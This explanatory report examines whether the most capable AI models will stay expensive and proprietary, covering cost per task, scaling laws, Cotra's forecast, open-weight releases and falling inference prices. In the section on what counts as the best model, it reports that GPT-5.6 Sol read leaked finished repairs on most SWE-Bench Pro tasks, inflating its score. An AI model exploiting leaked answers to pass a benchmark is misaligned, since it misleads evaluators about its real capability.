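# Will the most expensive AI models remain the best? Prices, open-weight models and forecasts of diffusion

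## What "best", "expensive" and "diffusion" mean here

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text and, increasingly, operate software for users. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and sell access to them over the internet, usually charging by the amount of text a model reads and writes. For most of the time since 2020, the top-ranked model has been one of theirs and has cost more to use than most of its rivals. Other developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, publish models that anyone can download. These have tended to be cheaper and somewhat weaker.

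Anyone forecasting how AI will spread has to judge whether the best systems will stay expensive and closed. If they do, a new capability may stay limited to some well-funded users for years. If prices fall fast, or downloadable copies follow soon, a rural clinic and a criminal group can both get the same capability a little later. But "best", "expensive" and "spread" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

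### Four costs

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips called GPUs. The developer pays for this before it sells anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train.

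Serving the model, or inference, means running it after training, and every answer uses chip time. The cost of that time depends on who owns the chips. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) puts one GPU-hour at $0.90 on the research team's local cluster and about $3.48 on the rental market.

The token price is what a provider charges its customers. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and providers list one price per million tokens read (input) and a higher one per million written (output). *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. In the long run, the token price has to cover the cost of serving the model, and usually part of the cost of training it and a profit too, but at any given moment it need not closely match these costs. Some providers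 list a price of zero. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) excluded such prices from *The Price of Progress*, a study of what it costs to run models on benchmarks, because they took them to be promotional offers.

Cost per task is what the buyer actually ends up paying to get something done. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write it for a single query as:

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

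The cost of a task depends as much on the number of tokens used as on the price of each. For example, a hypothetical Model A charges $2 per million output tokens and Model B charges $10. If A uses 90,000 output tokens to fix a bug and B uses 10,000 to fix the same bug, the fix costs 18 cents on A and 10 cents on B, ignoring input tokens, even though A's token price is a fifth of B's.

This happens often, mostly because current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the same lottery problem from a mathematics competition, and both solved it in much the same way. GPT-5.2 used about 460 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash about 11,700, so Gemini's answer cost two and a half times as much, even though its listed price was 78% lower. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the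 lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. Leaving reasoning tokens out of the bill removed 70% of these reversals. A May 2026 revision of the paper added tasks for agents (models that work through many steps with software tools), where reversals occurred in 32% of comparisons.

The cost of a task can vary even with the same model and token price, because many developers now let the buyer choose how much effort a model puts into a problem. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off did not always save money either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, needed an average of 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

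The buyer also pays for failed attempts. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, reports spending per task solved: $0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna, $17.46 for GPT-6 Astra (which was allowed twice as many steps) and $39.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's lighter line. Cost per task is therefore the fairest meaning of "expensive", but it depends on the model, the setting and the kind of work. For many older models only the token price is on record, so that has to be used instead.

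### What counts as the best model

The simplest measure of "best" is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once they all score near the top, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that measures models' performance and prices, removed IFBench from its index in June 2026. Benchmarks can also leak their answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, models repair real software, and the files supplied to them originally included each project's history, which contained the finished repair. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, at extra-high effort, read the finished repair on 75% of the tasks they examined. After they deleted the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

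A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so that no single faulty test decides the ranking. Two widely used indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the latter, which uses nine evaluations and weights four categories at 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

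Models' rankings depend on how those weights are chosen. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. A hypothetical model that scored 30 in every category would rank above it but score about ten points lower on knowledge work, the office work that many firms want done. The weights also change over time. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight in the June 2026 version, at 20%, but was no longer in the index by November, so scores from those two months aren't directly comparable. The index mainly tests work in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages separately.

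For a buyer, "best" has a narrower meaning, which is best at the buyer's own work. On *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian clinical policy, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.6% at a list price of about $0.75 per million tokens. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which list at $5 to $10. Of the more expensive models, only GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version, at about $10, scored clearly higher. The price comparison is rough because the benchmark records one list price per model without specifying whether it is for input or output. Some cheap models did much worse, with Qwen 3.8 Flash and Mistral Small, at about $0.15, both scoring 53.3%. Still, a clinic using these results could reasonably choose Gemini 3.8 Flash over some frontier models (those at or near the highest measured general capability of their time),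 paying about a tenth as much for a statistically indistinguishable score.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A closed or proprietary model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a partner, and customers send it requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* avoids calling open-weight models "open source" because many of their licences do not meet the full definition of open-source software. Some require a business to pay before it uses the weights commercially.

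Any hosting company can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of the chips. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues treat falling open-weight prices as a better sign of technical progress than falling closed-model prices, which may also reflect thinner profit margins.

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. In the official prices that *Harness-Bench* (2026) collected, the closed GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15. A model that is free to download can also be expensive to run. The version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Most people who use such a model will rent it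 from a host, as they would a closed one. The rent for this model is low, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens.

### The price-performance frontier

A model is on the price-performance frontier if no other model is both cheaper and at least as capable. Gundlach and colleagues call a model off this frontier "dominated", since a buyer who cares only about cost and score has no reason to choose it. The models below are invented.

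| Invented model | Released | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Year 1 | $0.05 | 40 |
| Birch | Year 1 | $0.30 | 55 |
| Cedar | Year 1 | $0.60 | 50 |
| Dogwood | Year 1 | $3.00 | 62 |
| Elm | Year 2 | $0.25 | 63 |
| Fir | Year 2 | $5.00 | 72 |

In Year 1, Birch dominates Cedar because it is cheaper and better. Ash, Birch and Dogwood make up the frontier, and which one to buy depends on how much the buyer values the extra points. In Year 2, Elm arrives and dominates both Birch and Dogwood, so the frontier becomes Ash, Elm and Fir.

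Real figures follow the same pattern. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 for $1.78 per task, GPT-5.5 at 55 for $0.99 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 for $0.04. None of the three is both better and cheaper than another. Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 and cost $0.79 more per task.

### Three claims

The expectation that the best AI will remain expensive and proprietary breaks down into three separate claims:

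(a) At any given date, the top model costs more than the rest.

(b) A given level of capability stays expensive.

(c) The top model is always proprietary.

Claim (a) is fragile if taken literally. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Opus 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 61 at $2.03 per task, ahead of Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 and cost $2.75, so the best model was briefly not the most expensive. The looser claim that the top model costs more than most alternatives still holds here, and it is the version that matters for a buyer on a budget.

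Claim (b) is about the price of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest cost at each date of reaching some chosen score, so testing it requires prices from more than one date. In the invented table, a score of 62 costs $3.00 in Year 1. In Year 2, Elm scores slightly higher for $0.25, a twelfth of the price, so claim (b) is false. The top model's price rises from $3.00 to $5.00 over the same period, and it is the most expensive model in both years, so claim (a) is true throughout.

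The price of a given level of performance can fall while the price of running the best model rises, because the best model keeps changing. Gundlach and colleagues find this pattern in real data. In their illustration, if the price of inference falls tenfold but gaining one more per cent of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, running the state-of-the-art model becomes ten times as expensive.

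Pilz and colleagues describe the same split in training. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment *i* at time *t* as *p* = *f*<sub>t</sub>(*i*). Better chips and methods raise the whole curve every year, so that *f*<sub>t+1</sub>(*i*) > *f*<sub>t</sub>(*i*). As a result, the investment needed for a given performance falls, which they call the access effect, and the performance from a given investment rises, which they call the performance effect. Large and small developers improve together, so a capability spreads while the biggest spenders stay ahead. If a task has a ceiling, though, the leaders eventually can't improve further and the others catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

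Claim (c) is about ownership and is independent of the other two. If Fir's developer published its weights, the top model would be open and still the most expensive on the list. Claim (c) is also the easiest to refute, because it would be false if an open-weight model ranked first on even one date.

### Access and use

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first users to everyone else. Diffusion of access means that more people can use the capability, while diffusion of use means that more people actually use it.

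Price limits access, but so do availability, internet connections and electricity. Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index by four points in June 2026, but nobody could buy it at the time. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that about a third of the world remains offline, and also mentions electricity as a constraint.

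The most quoted figures on use come from Microsoft, which defines diffusion as the share of people who used a generative AI product in a given period and estimates it from data its software sends back. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts that share at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Customers in both countries can buy much the same models at much the same list prices, so price can hardly explain that gap. The measure also doesn't distinguish someone who runs a frontier model all day from someone who asked a free chatbot one question. It tracks the spread of generative AI products, and a particular level of capability may spread at a very different speed.

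A forecast of access is a guess at when a cost will fall below someone's budget, so it needs an assumption about price. Suppose a task costs *C* today, a buyer can afford *B*, and the price of that capability falls by a factor of *k* each year. The buyer gets access after log(*C*/*B*) / log(*k*) years. With invented figures of $3.00 for the task today and 10 cents for the budget, the wait is about three years if prices fall threefold a year and about eighteen months if they fall tenfold. If claim (b) is true and the price does not fall, the buyer never gets access. For dangerous capabilities, the same formula gives the time available to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection against misuse depends on the interval between a leading developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious actors getting it.

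Forecasting use also requires the price, along with guesses about habit, trust, regulation and how much work it takes to fit a model into an existing business. Cost determines whether a model is cheaper than the person or software now doing the job, and how freely a firm will use it. At the June 2026 figures, a company running a thousand tasks a day would have paid $40 a day for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,780 for Claude Opus 4.8. It might reserve Opus for work where scoring twelve points higher on the index is worth the extra cost, and use DeepSeek for everything else.

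## 2020 to 2023: why the best model was expected to be the costliest

By the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had measured how a language model's quality depends on the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured how well each one predicted text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

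### What ten times more compute buys

If a developer chooses the model's size well, the curve for compute is a power law:

loss = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here *C* is the training compute and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss requires about a million times more compute. A developer that wants to stay ahead by adding compute has to keep multiplying its spending, and one with a small budget can't build the best model with the same methods.

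Larger models also cost more to run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 billion operations per token. Their results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The better model would cost far more to train and about 5.5 times as much per token to serve.

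The advice about size was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (which sets how strongly training adjusts the parameters at each stage) for short and long runs. This made the short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, which contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than training text.

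To test this, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most tasks. Because it was smaller, it needed about a quarter of Gopher's computation per token, so for a while one of the best models was much cheaper to run than weaker ones.

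Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a different formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and text, would lower the loss to 1.86. That is a fall of only 4% in the total, but almost 30% in the part that a better model can remove. Changing the split between size and text from Gopher's to Chinchilla's therefore gained nearly as much as the next tenfold increase in compute would, at no extra training cost.

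Serving costs can come down further. The usual summary of these results is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer expecting many customers can train a smaller model for much longer than the rule suggests, which wastes some training compute but makes every answer cheaper. Some developers also build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The expected link between quality and running cost was therefore already weakening by 2022, though the link between quality and training cost held up better.

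Both formulas are fits to data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no existing theory could predict the exponents for modern language models, and they offer a first one for cases where data is the limit. Buyers pay for performance on tasks, which can rise, level off or get worse while loss falls smoothly, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. The scaling laws were therefore a good reason to expect the biggest training budget to produce the lowest loss, but a weaker reason to expect the resulting model to be the best at any particular task.

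### The training bill

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined how fast the leaders' spending grew. It estimated the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Chips are still useful after a training run ends, so the estimates include only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones arrive.

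By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Using cloud rental prices instead doubled the estimated cost of a typical model but barely changed the growth rate, which was 2.5. The rate rose to about 2.9 when the team left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google doesn't sell them. At 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had claimed that developers would spend close to that in 2024.

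A newcomer has to raise much more than these figures suggest. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 took $800 million, twenty times the cost they attribute to the model. Including experiments and failed attempts, a whole project also uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. For the four models they studied most closely, pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

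*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a later, less precise estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. The estimate appears to come from Cottier and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a new measurement. The range is wide enough to matter for projections, since over three years the cost would multiply by 8 at the low end and by about 43 at the high end.

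Customers don't have to pay more each year as training costs rise, because a developer can spread the cost over everything it sells. If a $40 million model processes ten trillion tokens in its lifetime (an invented figure), recovering the training cost adds $4 per million tokens. At a hundred trillion tokens, it adds 40 cents. Rising training costs limit who can build the best model, but their effect on the price of using it depends on how much it is used.

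### Cotra's model of when a capability becomes affordable

The best-known forecast of the period, Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used these trends to estimate when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the world radically. Ajeya Cotra wrote the draft for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She began with several estimates of the compute such a system might need, most of them drawn from biology, including one based on the computing capacity of a human brain. She spread her probability across these estimates but kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report.

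Cost enters through three trends. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations required, cheaper hardware increases the number of operations a dollar buys, and companies become willing to spend more dollars. The system becomes affordable in the first year when:

largest budget × operations per dollar ≥ operations required

In this model, the first transformative system costs, by construction, about as much as anyone is willing to pay. The model also implies that the cost will fall afterwards, because the first two trends continue.

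Cotra mostly extended existing trends to forecast hardware prices and spending. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post on how the forecast has held up, the compute available to AI developers had been growing steadily for years, and planned data centres suggested that the growth would continue.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress rested on less evidence. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 model. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She also cited software for solving mixed integer programs, a class of optimisation problem. The time it needed on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. She took a range of halving times, 13 to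 36 months, from a colleague's summary of a third study, which covered six fields.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of these figures suggested, because researchers had been working directly on those narrow, well-defined problems, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system. She added that such a system might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. She invited readers to change the number, and wrote that of the model's four main components she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

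Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices and spending have held up well, but her assumption about algorithms has not. Astral Codex Ten relays John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that algorithmic efficiency had improved by about 200% a year, against the roughly 30% Cotra had assumed. Including hardware, spending and longer training runs, effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. If a system needs a thousand times more effective compute than is available, it comes within reach in about five and a half years at the lower rate and about three at the higher one. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI, compared with his earlier median of 2043 and the median of 2053 in Cotra's original report.

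The mistake matters even more for the price of a fixed capability. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of 3.7 in five years if efficiency improves by 30% a year, and by a factor of 243 if it improves by 200%. Anyone who accepted the 2020 assumption would have expected the best performance of the time to stay expensive for much longer than it did. Neither rate can safely be applied to every task. According to the same post, measured progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

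Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. If Cotra had used ranges, readers would have seen how much the answer depended on a number she had barely studied.

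### Why the biggest spenders keep their lead

Cotra's question was when the first developer could afford a system. Pilz and colleagues worked out what happens to everyone else. Like Cotra, they treat hardware and algorithms separately. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(investment))

They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 160-fold in four years. The actual drop was similar. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

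Pilz and colleagues then follow three developers with different budgets towards some "Capability X". Their diagram has no figures, so suppose that X costs $100 million to train at the start, that this falls threefold each year, and that budgets stay fixed:

| Developer (invented) | Training budget | Years until it can train X |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $50 million | 0.6 |
| Mid-sized firm | $1 million | 4.2 |
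| Individual | $10,000 | 8.4 |

The access effect lets smaller developers train X after a wait. By the time the mid-sized firm trains X, the large investor's $50 million buys what would have cost $5 billion at the start. This performance effect keeps the large investor ahead without any increase in its budget.

In reality the leaders also raise their budgets. Pilz and colleagues assumed, from an earlier estimate, that large developers double their spending on training compute every two years. At the later figure of 2.4 times a year, spending doubles about every nine months, so the gap should widen faster than they expected. Leaders can also keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and their internal teams probably pay less for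 them than outside customers do.

The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits. A ceiling can be technical, when a model has already extracted everything useful from its data, or practical, when better performance wouldn't make a product more useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from understanding rarer words. One buyer can reach a practical ceiling while others still benefit from better models.

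Hoffmann and colleagues' formula limits how much models can improve, because loss can't fall below 1.69. At Chinchilla's scale, a developer with ten times a rival's compute gets a loss 0.07 lower. At a thousand times that scale, the same tenfold advantage lowers loss by about 0.025. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no such minimum, so a tenfold advantage always means a loss 11% lower, although they expected the curve to flatten eventually. Whether the lead shrinks in practice depends on how much such small differences in loss matter. Pilz and colleagues note that some abilities improve sharply once a model passes a threshold, and that in trading or litigation a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

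Leading companies may also keep their customers after losing their technical advantage. In 2023, Google was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, and this kind of integration makes it harder for customers to switch to an equally good rival.

All of this assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption Pilz and colleagues drop near the end. A small company can rent a leading model, and anyone can use one whose parameters have been published or stolen. A budget of a few thousand dollars then buys far more than the table suggests.

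### "We have no moat"

This is more or less what happened in early 2023. In February, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to selected users, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. In April, a Google engineer circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could defend its lead against people working with open models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau.

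Sernau's evidence was a list of what volunteers and university groups had built in about six weeks:

| Date in 2023 | Project | Result | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca-LoRA | Adapts LLaMA to follow instructions, within hours on one consumer graphics card | Not given |
| 19 March | Vicuna | Claims parity with Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge | $300 |
| 25 March | GPT4All | Offers a model and a collection of others in one place | $100 |
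| 3 April | Koala | Users prefer it to ChatGPT, or have no preference, more than half the time | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | People choose it over ChatGPT in 48.3% of comparisons | Not given |

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this cheap. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can change every parameter. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction for each block of them. A block of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers contains 25 million parameters. If the correction is the product of two thin blocks, 5,000 by 4 and 4 by 5,000, only 40,000 numbers need training. People can also share and stack these corrections, so improvements from different groups accumulate.

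Sernau concluded from this the opposite of what the scaling laws implied. He argued that many people making cheap, daily improvements to small models would overtake a company that retrained a giant one from scratch, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He thought Google should publish the weights of its own smaller models.

But the costs in his list cover only the last step of training. The $300 for Vicuna paid for adjusting a model, which Meta had already trained at its own expense, on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Both the base model and the examples came from companies with large budgets. One project on his list started from scratch. The chip company Cerebras used the Chinchilla recipe to train models with GPT-3's architecture. They beat earlier copies of GPT-3 by a wide margin, but GPT-3 was almost three years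 old. This result fits the access effect well and is weak evidence about whether others could catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier.

Human preferences like those Sernau cited for Koala and Open Assistant could also make a model seem closer to ChatGPT than it was. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate a stronger closed one, which is a form of distillation. Imitation improved their style and made them better at following instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference.

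The same study concludes that a company can protect its advantage by training a powerful base model. It adds that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's style without paying for expensive training examples. On this view, Sernau was wrong that cheap fine-tuning could replace an expensive base model, but he could still be right about the companies' prospects if someone kept giving such models away. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

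## 2024 to early 2025: falling prices, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By the end of 2024, a model that matched GPT-4's score on a well-known science test cost about 12 cents per million tokens.

### How the price of GPT-4's performance fell

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured this decline using six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, coding, two levels of mathematics and people's preferences between chatbots. They gave each model a single price, an average that counts the input price three times and the output price once. GPT-4's price is therefore (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50.

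The team then chose a score and went through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reached the score at a lower price than any model before it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33%. Six models remain at that threshold:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
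| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. Its slope gives a constant yearly rate of decline, which here is a factor of 40:

price after *t* years = starting price / 40<sup>*t*</sup>

The actual prices didn't fall this smoothly. They dropped 46-fold in eleven weeks, from Mistral Large to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then barely moved for seven months. Comparing only the first and last models gives a decline of about 26-fold per year.

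Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the estimated rates of price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, and it rests on four models released within seven months. The lowest price of reaching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 62-fold. The regression extends that pace to a whole year, so the 900-fold fall is an extrapolation that no buyer has seen in practice. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raised the median rate from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch doubted that the fastest declines would last.

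### How far to trust these rates

GPT-4 scored only slightly better than chance on GPQA Diamond. The test's questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and Epoch's scores on it have a standard error of around three percentage points. The 40-fold rate therefore applies to the price of matching that score, not to the price of everything GPT-4 could do.

The price of "GPT-4 level" performance depends on the benchmark. In mid-December 2024, the cheapest model in Epoch's data to match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $0.12. On MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86%, the cheapest match cost $2.19, about 18 times as much. On HumanEval, a short coding test, GPT-3.5 Turbo outscored GPT-4 by 71% to 67% in June 2023. By that measure, GPT-4-level coding became eleven times cheaper within three months, though few programmers who had used both models would have agreed that GPT-3.5 Turbo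 coded as well as GPT-4.

Benchmark contamination could also make prices appear to fall faster than they did. If a developer trains a small model on test questions, or on material chosen to resemble them, the model can match GPT-4 on the test without matching it elsewhere. Epoch itself wrote that such practices seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the prices it measured fell fastest.

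The study tracks the price per token but doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. Epoch checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the full cost fell by a factor of 200 per year, while the token price fell by a factor of 400.

But the team had excluded reasoning models, whose long outputs make their token prices hard to compare with those of other models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis paid $2,767 to run its tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and $109 to run them on GPT-4o. The tests cost 25 times as much on o1, although its price per output token was only six times as high.

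Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says in a footnote that the 2025 study "isn't ideal evidence" for models that benefit from long outputs and is probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. The article instead suggests a decline of very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. At 7 times a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $2 in two years. At 50 times a year, it would cost 4 cents. A given capability doesn't stay expensive at either rate, but a school or a small firm could afford it much sooner at the faster one.

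### Why sellers could charge less

Developers learned to get more from small models. The investment firm a16z says a major reason is that they trained these models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. It also says that profit margins shrank because competing hosts could offer open models from Meta and Mistral. Some prices fell for existing models. In September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20, and the model's score stayed the same.

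It is unclear how much of the decline came from thinner profit margins. Epoch looked for evidence and found nothing conclusive. However, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that prices fell much less among models with open licences, whose hosts have less margin to give up. This suggests that at least part of the overall fall came from closed developers accepting lower margins, which can happen only once.

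From GPT-4 until the summer of 2024, the best models became cheaper too. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each set a new record on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's data, at $37.50, $15.00, $7.50 and $6.00. A forecaster that summer could reasonably have concluded that top performance was getting cheap. OpenAI then released o1, first as a preview in September 2024, at $15 for input and $60 for output, or about $26 by Epoch's weighting. That was more than four times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 also used many more tokens.

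### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model that it said performed on par with o1. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. According to its release notes, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1 and allowed customers to train their own models on R1's answers.

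OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1's output. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, a newsletter Ege Erdil wrote for Epoch AI at the end of that month, rounds this to "around 30 times". DeepSeek had published results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Erdil thought o1 was probably a little better than this suggests, because developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models, but he considered the two comparable for most uses.

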